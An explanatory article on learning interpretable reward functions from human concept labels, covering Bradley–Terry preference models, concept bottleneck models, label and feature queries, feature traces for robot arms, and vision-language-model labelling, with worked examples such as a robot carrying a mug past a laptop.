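# Learning reward functions from human-provided concept labels

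## What is a reward function built from concepts?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a situation, a course of action or an answer, with higher numbers for whatever someone wants more of. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives this number, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. A reward function built from concepts is one that people can read. They first teach a machine to score properties they care about, such as "near the laptop" or "honest", and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The idea comes from robotics and image classification, and researchers have since applied it to the language models behind chatbots.

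### Rewards and human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The state is the current temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by turning the heater on and off more or less at random. Over many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that earns more reward. The sequence of states in one attempt is a trajectory, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted. The setup is usually simpler for a language model, where the prompt is the state, the full answer is the action, and the reward is a single score for the whole answer.

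A reward function for driving is harder to write down than the thermostat's. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a driver trades off (following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane) and said that, although they could drive competently, they could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. So researchers try to infer the true reward, meaning the one the person has in mind, from what the person does or chooses. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note in a footnote that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by taste, and perhaps inconsistently. Researchers know the true reward exactly only in simulated tests, where the experimenter writes it down first.

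People can give evidence about the true reward by performing the task themselves, which produces a trajectory called a demonstration. This works for driving, but not for tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, which nobody can steer well by hand. For such cases, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used preference comparisons instead. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward seems hard to write by hand.

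To get from choices to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the probability that one will beat the other. Fitting a reward function means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far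 better, so the probability in their version never rises above 0.95. According to Lambert, most preference tuning of language models still uses reward models of the Bradley–Terry type.

### The two steps

Nothing so far restricts what r looks like inside. In the concept-based form, an input x (a robot's path, or a prompt with its answer) first goes through a concept function c(x), which turns it into a short list of concept scores, one number per concept. The reward is then

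r(x) = w · c(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x)

where each weight w says how much its concept counts, and in which direction. Concept labels, which are people's judgements of a concept in particular examples, train the function c. Demonstrations or preference comparisons then settle the weights.

Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. (The mug and laptop come from Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*; the numbers are invented.) The robot's owner cares about two concepts, nearness to the laptop and tilt of the mug, and the robot scores each from 0 to 1 over a whole path. The owner wants less of both, so their true weights are negative, −2 for nearness and −1 for tilt. Path A keeps the mug upright but passes almost over the laptop, while path B goes well around the laptop but tilts the mug.

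| Path | Nearness (weight −2) | Tilt (weight −1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.6 − 0.1 = −1.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 |

B's reward is 0.8 higher than the other path's. The logistic function of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the owner prefers B about 69% of the time when comparing the two.

The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off the owner would accept, which here is two tenths more tilt for one tenth less nearness. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the overall size of the weights determines how consistently the owner chooses. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps the ratio the same, but the gap between the paths' rewards grows to 8, and the owner now picks B more than 999 times in a thousand.

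Bobu and colleagues (2022) define the reward as a weighted sum of the concepts because this leaves few numbers to learn, though they note that their method would also work with a non-linear function of the concepts. The weighted sum also keeps the reward readable.

### Why people teach the concepts separately

One obvious way to avoid this labelling is to program the concept functions by hand. This is easy for nearness, which is a distance between two sets of coordinates, but the designer must also list every relevant concept. Suppose the owner also minds the mug passing over an open notebook. Two paths with the same nearness and tilt get the same reward whatever the weights, even if one crosses the notebook, so the owner can't express this objection through any amount of feedback on these two concepts. Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks, nobody can list everything relevant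 in advance. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) retells a standard example in which a robot earns reward for the dust it sweeps up. Its best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because the reward has no term for adding dust to the floor.

The other way is to skip concepts and have a neural network learn the reward directly from raw input, such as camera pixels, joint angles or text. This avoids the risk of leaving a concept off the list, but a great many reward functions then fit the same data. Bobu and colleagues (2022) point out that from a single demonstration that keeps the cup away from the laptop, a robot could equally conclude that the person likes the cup upright or likes curved paths.

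Even the mug example has this problem. Suppose all the robot knows is that the owner chose B over A. The true weights explain that. So do a weight of 0 on nearness and +1 on tilt, since B tilts the mug more, and a robot with those weights would pour coffee over the desk. One more comparison exposes the error: give the owner a path C that matches B on nearness but tilts the mug only 0.1, and the owner will tend to choose C where the faulty reward favours B. With two concepts, a few well-chosen comparisons do the job. With thousands of pixels there are vastly more wrong rewards to rule out, and the data has to be large and varied enough to rule them out. (In the limit, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration at all. Ng and Russell had already described the whole set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse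 reinforcement learning*, in 2000.)

A reward network trained on raw input is also unreadable. An owner who could read the faulty reward above would spot the +1 on tilt at once, but in a network the same mistake would be spread over a huge number of unnamed parameters.

Teaching concepts separately falls between these two approaches. A network learns "near the laptop" from examples, so nobody has to program it, and the last step only has to set a handful of weights. The teaching takes human effort, however. Bobu and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a hundred robotics papers and concluded that better-structured representations improve alignment and performance but always require more human work. The first difficulty is also reduced rather than removed, because somebody still has to think of the notebook, but the owner can now add it with some more teaching, where before it took a programmer.

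### From hand-coded features to concept bottlenecks

Roboticists usually call a concept a feature, and they used weighted sums of features as rewards before there was any method for teaching the features. Abbeel and Ng assumed a true reward of the form R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s), where s is a state, w\* is a list of weights, and φ(s) is a list of features that the designer supplies, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It adds up each feature over the expert's trajectories and compares the totals with the learner's. It then searches for weights that give the expert a higher reward than every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the totals nearly match. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy whose totals nearly match the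 expert's earns nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

This guarantee covers only behaviour. Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure may never recover the expert's reward function. That hardly mattered for their purpose, but it is a significant limitation for anyone who wants to read the weights and trust them.

In this early work, the designer coded the features by hand. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and an extension of the method also replaced the precomputed spatial features with raw input. The experiments used highly simplified benchmarks. The method kept an existing assumption that the probability of a demonstrator choosing a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With only two trajectories to choose from, this is again the Bradley–Terry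 rule. Deep inverse reinforcement learning of this kind removed the need to hand-code features, but it needs a lot of data, as described above. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues returned to the weighted sum, but had a person teach the robot each feature before giving any demonstration of the task. For instance, the person could guide the robot's arm outwards from above the laptop, a movement called a "feature trace".

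Meanwhile, researchers in image classification had arrived at much the same structure. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the term "concept bottleneck model" for a model in which a function g maps the input to concept scores and a second function f maps those scores to the final output. The prediction is f(g(x)), so it depends on the input x only through the concept scores. The two-step reward has this form, with the concept function as g and the weighted sum as f.

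Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from knee x-rays to predict how severe a patient's arthritis was from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error on the severity grade of 0.418 against 0.441. It did slightly worse on bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and 200 species to tell apart. There the best bottleneck got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. One caveat to the x-ray result is that radiologists use those same ten concepts when they assign the grade, so medicine had already drawn up the list of concepts. Nobody has drawn up such a list for mugs and laptops.

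The bottleneck is attractive because a person can edit it. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is only an artefact of the image, she can change that one score and the prediction updates. In the mug example, if path B's nearness should have been 0.7, correcting it lowers B's reward from −0.9 to −1.9 and puts A slightly ahead. Such edits only make sense if the score tracks the named concept, which *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) disputes, and if no other information leaks through the score into the reward.

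Concept bottlenecks also predate 2020. Koh and colleagues trace them to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon surpassed in accuracy.

### Who names the concepts, and who labels them

In the methods described so far, people name a concept first and the machine then learns it from labels. People can also train a network without concepts, search it for units that respond to something recognisable, and then name those units. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) treats the two approaches as separate families, because a concept bottleneck needs concept labels in its training data, while the second approach looks for concepts in a network that is already trained.

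Discovered concepts don't need labelled examples, but someone has to name them. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) builds its bottleneck from concepts that the network has formed by itself, and a person must then look through the images that most strongly activate each one to work out what it represents. The paper calls this its main limitation and says it does not scale to many concepts. Worse, the wanted concept may be missing. When Koh and colleagues used a linear readout to predict bird attributes from an ordinary network, they got 9.3% wrong, against about 3% for networks that had learned the attributes from labels. A robot's network might likewise contain a unit for "arm stretched out over the desk", which often coincides with being near the laptop but is a different concept. An owner who cares about the laptop would do better to start with a supplied concept.

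Supplied concepts require many labels, though. Labelling ten concepts on 36,369 x-rays takes more than 360,000 labels, and labelling 112 attributes on 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of getting human concept labels as a standing challenge for the method. In image classification, models trained on pictures paired with text have largely replaced human labelling, according to the short history in *CHOQOLATE* (2026). These models can score how well a photograph fits the words "black wings" without anyone labelling photographs for that concept.

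*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) builds a two-step reward for chatbot answers from ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and readability. The researchers chose the concept names, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the labels. A caption in the paper mistakenly describes the scores as "human-annotated". The labels are meant to stand in for human judgement, but an honesty score trained on them approximates what GPT-4o labels as honest, and the training does not ensure that this matches what people consider honest.

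## How can people teach a concept by labelling examples?

Labelling the examples herself is the most reliable way for an owner to get a concept score for "near the laptop" that matches what she means by it. The bird photographs took roughly a million labels, far more than she will provide. A home robot can expect perhaps ten minutes of someone's time, and what it learns depends heavily on which questions it asks.

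### Demonstration, label and feature queries

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguished three types of question that a robot can ask its teacher when learning skills such as scooping and pouring. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) later adapted these questions to concepts.

In a demonstration query, the machine picks the objects and the person arranges them, such as by putting the mug beside the laptop, and then labels the result. In a label query, the machine arranges the whole scene and the person only answers yes or no. In a feature query, the machine asks a general question about the concept without using a scene, such as "Does the size of the objects matter?", and the answer determines which measurements go into the concept function.

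| Query | Who builds the example | What the person does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | Arranges the objects and labels the scene | About 10 minutes per 100 |
| Label | The machine | Answers yes or no | About 2 minutes per 100 |
| Feature | Nobody | Answers a general question about the concept | A few questions per concept |

The demonstration and labelling times come from Bobu and colleagues and are for an expert user. A newcomer would presumably be slower at both.

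A demonstration takes five times as long as a label, but it lets the person choose informative scenes and show the concept present as often as absent. In a label query, the machine chooses the scenes, and if they are uninformative, the person's answers will be too. Both methods record only whether the concept is present in a scene, whereas a feature trace orders a whole sequence of scenes by how strongly the concept applies.

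A person can speed up learning by answering a few feature queries. Bobu and colleagues used three: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on absolute or relative position, and whether size matters. For "upright", the first answer removes everything about the second object from the input. The three answers sped up learning for every concept in the study, whether the examples came from labels or from demonstrations. But a wrong answer can permanently remove information the machine needs. Suppose the mug's owner says that size doesn't matter, when she actually cares about the distance to the laptop's edge rather than its centre. The machine then discards the laptop's dimensions, and no number of later labels can teach it where the edge is.

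People seem to find feature queries natural. Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people videos of made-up tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to loosely resemble making a sandwich, and let them ask questions before trying the tasks themselves. Participants asked roughly 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot that asked all three types. They found label queries the easiest to answer, and 72% of them thought feature queries were the smartest, according to Georgia Tech, the researchers' university.

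A feature query only works if the person understands the feature. Nobody could answer a question about the fourteenth number in a robot's input, for example. Participants in the first experiment often made their questions easier to understand by acting out what they meant, for instance by lowering a block without tilting it while asking whether that was allowed. About 62% of their questions involved handling or pointing at something. Familiarity with the task probably helps too. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added feature queries to comparisons between car trajectories. Participants in its user study were comfortable answering these queries despite limited technical background, but all of them had driven for at least a year.

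### Why rare concepts waste labels

Many concepts people care about are absent most of the time. Suppose a simulator scatters objects at random, and the mug ends up above the laptop in 1% of scenes. A person who labels 100 random scenes will see one positive example on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. To collect 100 positives, she would have to label about 10,000 scenes, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at the expert's pace.

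Her other 9,900 answers are nearly all "no", which the machine could have predicted, so they add little information. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries one bit of information, while an answer that is "no" 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. Accuracy is also misleading when a concept is rare, because a classifier that has learned nothing can be right 99% of the time by always answering "no".

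Whether demonstrations are worth their extra time depends on how rare the concept is. In ten minutes, the expert can build 100 demonstrations, half of them positive, or label 500 random scenes. At 1% prevalence, the 500 labels include five positives, compared with 50 from the demonstrations. For seven of the nine concepts that Bobu and colleagues studied, random scenes averaged about eight positives for every 100 negatives. At that rate, 500 labels include about 37 positives, and demonstrations lose most of their advantage. So a method that finds positives more often than chance might provide the benefits of demonstrations in the time it takes to label scenes.

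### Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping

Bobu and colleagues' method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, addresses a mismatch between the data a robot has and the data that is easy to learn from. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a large set of points on the surfaces the camera can see. Learning "near" from point clouds takes thousands of labelled examples. Learning it from the objects' exact coordinates takes far fewer, but a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have those coordinates.

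A simulator has both. Every simulated scene comes with a point cloud and with the true position, orientation and size of each object, and since both describe the same scene, one label is correct for both. The method uses this as follows:

1. The person answers the three feature queries, which strip irrelevant measurements from the input.
2. The person labels simulated scenes in batches of 100. Between batches, a small neural network learns to predict the labels from the remaining coordinates and sizes.
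3. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all.
4. A larger network learns the concept from the point clouds of those 80,000 scenes. The robot uses this network, which needs no coordinates.

With 500 human labels, the small network produces 160 automatic labels for each human one. Any mistakes it makes carry over into the automatic labels, so its accuracy limits the quality of every later step.

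The small network trains quickly enough to help choose the next batch of scenes, in a procedure known as active learning. There are three ways to pick a scene. A random query shows random objects in random positions, and so covers parts of the space that nobody has labelled yet. A confusion query looks for a scene that the partly trained network scores as close as possible to 0.5, on its current boundary between yes and no. An augment query takes a scene that the person has already labelled with the rarer answer and shifts it slightly, on the assumption that the neighbours of a positive are often positive too. (Section-long treatments of active learning usually rank questions by expected information gain, a more general version of the same idea.)

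Mixing random and confusion queries worked most consistently across the nine concepts, and adding augment queries helped further, especially with few labels. The benefit was largest for the rarest concepts. For "near" and "forward", which random scenes often satisfy, random queries alone did well.

All nine concepts were spatial: two versions of "above" (one measures an angle, the other how far the objects overlap when seen from overhead), "near", "upright", horizontal alignment, vertical alignment, "forward", "front" and "top". The experimenters wrote an exact formula for each concept; the value of "near", for example, falls to zero once the objects are more than 30 cm apart. They also used these formulas to answer the queries. No person labelled anything in the main experiments, so the number of "human" labels is the number of queries to a simulated teacher.

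The comparison method trained the larger network directly on the teacher's labels, without the small network in between. The test set contained 20,000 scenes, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50%. After 500 labels, or ten minutes of an expert's time, bootstrapping classified at least 80% of the scenes correctly for most concepts. The direct method eventually reached about 70% on "near" and the two versions of "above", which depend only on where the objects are. It did no better than guessing on the other six concepts, which also depend on the object's shape. For example, a robot has to recognise which end of a bottle is the top before it can judge whether the bottle is upright.

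Demonstrations reached 80% after about 200 examples, fewer than the number of labels needed. But at six seconds each, those demonstrations take twenty minutes, so well-chosen labels took less time overall, at least at the expert's pace.

If a concept is rare in use, a network with 80% accuracy can be wrong about most of the scenes it flags. Suppose the network is right 80% of the time on both positives and negatives, and 7% of scenes are positive. Out of 1,000 scenes, it correctly flags 56 of the 70 positives but wrongly flags 186 of the 930 negatives, so about three in four of its flags are wrong.

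Using the concept as a reward is an even harder test, because the robot seeks the highest score, and the network can mistakenly give high scores to scenes that don't fit the concept. Bobu and colleagues tested this by taking 1,000 scenes in which the concept was absent and moving one object to wherever the network gave the highest score. They describe the results as satisfactory for most concepts, with over 50% of the final scenes satisfying the true formula. For several concepts learned with the direct method, the figure was little more than 10%. This is a clear improvement, but the robot could still be confidently wrong in a large share of cases. The results also come from a single random seed.

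The researchers then used the learned concepts on a real Franka Panda arm with a depth camera. A user picked a concept and two objects, and the robot worked out where to move one of them. It found good positions for objects it had never seen, though the researchers report no success rate. The robot had trouble when much of an object was hidden from the camera, and the moved object sometimes hit the other one because the score didn't account for collisions. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to find out how well concepts taught by real people perform, since people's mistakes may not resemble the random errors in their simulations.

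The method also depends on a simulator that contains the relevant facts. A simulator can compute nearness and tilt from coordinates, but it has no coordinates for computing whether an answer is honest.

### PRESCA and the first positive example

An augment query starts from a positive example, and finding the first one can take a long time. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, find it by drawing on the user's knowledge of the task. Their system, PRESCA, is for users who want an agent to avoid a situation that the agent can't yet recognise.

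The test uses a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft world on a 7-by-7 grid, where the agent has to deliver a ladder to a target. It can pick up planks and craft a ladder, or enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area. The agent works from images and has no concept of a storage area, but in the simplest version of the test it can already tell when it is carrying the broken ladder.

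The user tells the system that being in the storage area must come before having the broken ladder. The agent then wanders at random until "has broken ladder" switches from false to true. The state just before the switch must be inside the storage area, so it is a positive example that nobody had to label. The system collects 40 of these seed examples.

The method then assumes that a concept that is true in one state is probably still true a few steps away, so short random walks from the seed states should produce more positives. It also assumes that the concept is rare, so nearly all states from a long random exploration should be negatives. The user labels both sets of states until there are 100 positives and 200 negatives, and a classifier is trained on them.

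This becomes harder when the known concept lies further along the chain. Suppose the agent can only recognise that it has a ladder. A ladder can come from planks as well as from the broken one, so the state before it appears is only a possible positive for "has broken ladder", and the user has to check it. PRESCA first has to learn the intermediate concept, which requires more labels. To reduce the number the user must provide, the user draws boxes around the part of an image that shows the intermediate concept, and the system finds images with similar patches and labels those itself. These labels are noisy, but the system only has to learn an intermediate concept accurately enough to find candidates. If too many candidates are wrong, the system goes back to asking for ordinary labels.

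| Concept the agent already recognises | Labels | Boxes | Labels if the user draws no boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 303 | – | – |
| Has a ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Has put the ladder at the target | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In the simplest case, the system needed 303 labels to fill the quota of 300 examples, so it seems to have chosen well which states to show. Soni and colleagues did not run random queries for comparison, so they did not measure how many labels this saved. If the storage area had made up 1% of states, random queries would have needed about 10,000 labels to reach 100 positives.

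Once the classifier exists, the agent receives a reward of −2 every time it visits a state that the classifier marks as storage. This adds one learned concept to the reward, with a weight that the researchers set by hand. On all ten maps, the agent delivered the ladder and respected the user's wish. An agent with the original reward also delivered the ladder on every map, but it always went through the storage area. The researchers had ensured this by adding a bonus of 2 for picking up the broken ladder. With the penalty, a single step in the storage area cancels that bonus.

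The perfect score is limited evidence, because the agent faced only ten small maps and a simulated user answered every question correctly. The paper also doesn't report the storage classifier's accuracy, so readers have to infer its quality from the agent's behaviour. The approach only suits concepts with a recognisable consequence. Being near a laptop, for example, isn't a precondition for much except perhaps spilling coffee on it, and the owner wouldn't want to damage the laptop to collect examples.

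### Labels from vision-language models

More recent work often uses vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to label examples. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The model can score how similar a picture is to the concept's name, detect the named object in the picture, or answer a question about whether the concept is present.

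*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) checked the quality of such labels in five simulated tasks and video games. It trained policies rather than rewards, so the policies chose actions directly from the concept scores. With perfect labels taken from the games, the method needed 300 to 5,000 labels per game, compared with 1 to 15 million for an earlier method, and earned nearly the same reward. It saved labels by training several copies of the concept network and requesting labels only for states on which the copies disagreed.

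The researchers then had GPT-4o supply the labels. It got 13% of them wrong in a grid game with moving obstacles and 30% in one with a key and a locked door, and agents trained on its labels earned 88% and 83% of the maximum reward. In the Atari games Boxing and Pong, it got 82% and 87% wrong, and the agents earned less than a quarter of the maximum. Many of the Atari concepts are positions with hundreds of possible values, which are much harder to label than a yes-or-no question. The error rates come from only 50 observations per game, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

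The results look better with a newer model and real scenes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, asked GPT-5.1 yes-or-no questions about photographs of a robot's workspace, such as whether the bread was inside the microwave. A small model learned the concepts from these answers, and a decision tree used them to choose the robot's next skill, so this is again a policy. When the tree also had the concept scores from the previous step, the robot got an average of 95% of the way through storing fruit and snacks before its first wrong choice, 85% through heating bread, 95% through preparing a cola and 37% through brewing coffee. When a vision-language model was asked directly for the next skill, the averages were 43%, 68%, 20% and 5%.

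Performance fell substantially on all four tasks when Wen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answers with similarity scores from an older model, CLIP. A photograph of bread next to a microwave can score quite high for the phrase "bread inside microwave". The researchers warn that even direct questions may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complicated spatial relations, which a robot's owner is likely to care about.

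None of these figures measures how often the model's labels agree with a person's. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the games' own records, and completion rates measure the robot's choices. *RoboReward* (2026) comes closest to a comparison with people. It tested vision-language models that score a robot's performance directly, without concepts, and found that none did well across all tasks. A model trained to give such scores taught a real robot better than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but not as well as rewards from people did.

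Some researchers therefore treat machine labels as hints. In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a robot's policy learns to reconstruct a vision-language model's concepts as a side task, rather than receiving them as input. This directs its exploration towards the relevant objects. The method tolerated noisy labels, and a real Franka arm using it succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the meaning of a concept change during training. A language model writes a rough function for "left of", and the agent then adjusts it to earn more reward in a particular game. This helps because the useful meaning of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is only useful on the same platform, while in Seaquest the height of a diver makes no difference. But this approach needs an existing reward, so someone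 who is teaching concepts in order to build the reward can only adjust them against people's judgements.

People still need to do some labelling. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) warns that models which rely too heavily on machine annotations can learn concepts that differ from what people mean, and proposes refining them with a small number of annotations. Machine labels could also help choose which scenes a person sees, much as PRESCA's rough classifiers do. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of scenes, and a vision-language model detects 80% of the positives but also flags 10% of the negatives. More than nine in ten of the flagged scenes would be negatives, so the model's labels alone would teach the concept poorly. But a person who labelled 100 flagged scenes would find seven or eight positives, compared with about one in 100 random scenes. If she labelled only flagged scenes, she would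 never see the positives that the model misses, so some of her scenes should still be chosen at random.

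## How can people teach a concept by ordering or comparing situations?

A yes-or-no label records that the mug is near the laptop, but not how near. The reward function needs a number for nearness, because a mug 5 cm from the laptop should usually lower the reward more than one at 25 cm. The owner could score each scene from 0 to 1, but her scores would be unreliable. She would find it easier to say which of two scenes has more of the concept, or which scenes resemble each other, and researchers have found ways to turn such answers into numbers.

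### Why ordering is easier than scoring

Bobu and colleagues (2022) argue against asking people for exact scores because a robot would need far more of them than anyone would want to provide, and because people are known to be bad at putting precise numbers on what they want. Similarly, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *SIRL* that people judge similarity better in relative terms than with a number or a yes or no.

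Suppose the owner gives a mug 10 cm from the laptop a score of 0.7 today and 0.5 tomorrow, after seeing mugs that were even closer. Her flatmate never scores anything above 0.6. A network trained on all these scores gets conflicting targets, even though the two people agree about which of any two mugs is nearer. Their ordering stays the same however each of them stretches or shifts the scale.

The drawback is that each comparison provides at most one bit of information. It shows which scene has more of the concept but not how much more, so the person needs a quick way to provide many comparisons.

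### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace. To teach nearness to the laptop, the owner places the robot's hand directly above the middle of the laptop and guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot records the states along the way and assumes that each state has more of the concept than every later one. She then starts from other heights and moves in other directions, because repeating the same movement would teach the robot little more. To teach tilt, she starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright.

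A trace of 21 states contains 210 pairs of an earlier and a later state, so ten traces give 2,100 ordered pairs. This is a lot of data for ten arm movements, but the count somewhat overstates how much information the pairs contain. In each trace, the 20 comparisons between neighbouring states already imply the other 190.

A neural network c(s) then learns to give each state s a concept score. By the Bradley–Terry rule, applied here to concept scores instead of rewards, the difference c(s) − c(s′) determines P(s over s′), the probability that s has more of the concept than s′. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. The first part of the loss covers order along a trace:

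L_order = −Σ log P(s over s′), summed over all pairs in which s comes before s′

If the network scores the earlier state 0.8 and the later one 0.3, P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, P is 0.38 and the pair adds 0.97, so training to reduce the loss pushes the scores toward the right order.

Order within each trace is not enough, because it doesn't determine how situations in different traces compare. Suppose one trace starts high above the laptop and another starts just over the keyboard. The network could score the high trace from 9 down to 6 and the low one from 3 down to 0, and still order every pair within each trace correctly. But it would then score a mug well off to the side, at the end of the high trace, as nearer the laptop than a mug just over the keyboard.

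The second part of the loss prevents this by assuming that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value:

L_equal = −Σ [log P(s over s′) + log P(s′ over s)], summed over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends

This is smallest when the two scores are equal and both probabilities are one half. Such a pair adds 1.39 to the loss, while a pair whose scores differ by 2 adds 2.25. Ten traces have 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, which makes 90 equal-value pairs. (The 2021 paper writes both parts as a single loss, with a target of 1 or 0 for ordered pairs and 0.5 for equal ones.)

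The total loss is L_order + λ L_equal, where λ sets the weight of the second term. Since 2,100 ordered pairs can easily outweigh 90 equal-value pairs, Bobu and colleagues included each equal-value pair five times and set λ to 10, so the 90 pairs in effect count as 4,500. They also rescaled each learned concept to a common range so that the weights in the reward reflect the concepts' relative importance.

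### What a trace assumes

The method assumes that the concept decreases steadily along each trace. People's hands wobble, but a small wobble reverses only a few of the 210 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry rule allows for some mistakes.

The assumption of shared extremes is more restrictive. One concept in the experiments, "between objects", had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value on the line between them. A trace that starts on that line has an intermediate starting value, so treating it as equal to the starting values of other traces would teach the robot something false.

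The person can correct this by giving the start or end of a trace a relative value, as a percentage of the concept's range. If she says that a trace starts at 30%, the training adds the missing 70% of the range to the start's score before comparing it with other starts. The 2021 version used a rating from 0 to 10 instead. People are bad at giving exact scores like these, but she has to give at most two per trace, and none for most concepts.

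Traces also don't show how far apart the scores should be. A weighted sum depends on the size of each score, so it matters whether nearness fades evenly over 30 cm or stays high and then drops sharply at 25 cm. Both versions produce the same ordered pairs, so the pairs don't determine which one the network learns. The learned scores will probably be spaced fairly evenly if the recorded states are, which suits the concepts in these experiments because most of them are distances. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might find it cumbersome to teach concepts with sudden jumps, such as hard limits. They also doubt that people would know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

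### How close the traced concepts came

The researchers first tested the method with an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked, guiding a real Jaco robot arm. The expert taught six concepts:

- distance from the table
- tilt of the cup
- nearness to a laptop
- nearness to a laptop in a place not used in training
- nearness to a person, with more weight on the space in front of them
- "between objects"

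Each concept had an exact formula. The researchers compared its values with the learned scores in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the error by an untrained network's error, so a result of 1 meant that the robot had learned nothing. For each number of traces, they repeated the test with ten different selections from the expert's collection.

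Four traces were enough for the table and laptop concepts, but the more complicated concepts needed more. As the number of traces grew, the error fell for most concepts, and the results depended less on which traces the robot got. With ten traces, the learned scores closely resembled the true ones for every concept except "between objects", where the network learned the general shape but missed the details.

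This success depended on limiting the network's input. The robot's state included 27 coordinates for its joints and the objects, plus nine numbers for the orientation of its hand. When the network received all 36, it often learned accidental patterns, particularly for nearness to a person and for the laptop in a new place. The main results therefore come from networks that received only positions or only orientation, whichever the concept required. An automatic test picked the right set about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the learned concept worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the person instead, which would be a feature query of the kind described earlier. Even the 27 coordinates were too many for "between objects", and the network learned the concept's finer detail when it received only the nine that mattered.

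Owners aren't experts, so the researchers also ran a user study with 12 people from their campus, 11 of them men, all aged 18 to 30 with technical backgrounds. The study was held online because of the pandemic, and participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. They watched an instruction video and practised on one concept, with feedback. Each then gave ten traces for each of three concepts (the table, the laptop and nearness to a person) without seeing the results until the end.

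The novices' concepts were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were. They were somewhat worse than concepts an expert taught in the same simulator, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gap, and the researchers say the result doesn't mean novices teach as well as experts. Noise that seems tolerable in one concept can also add up when a reward combines several.

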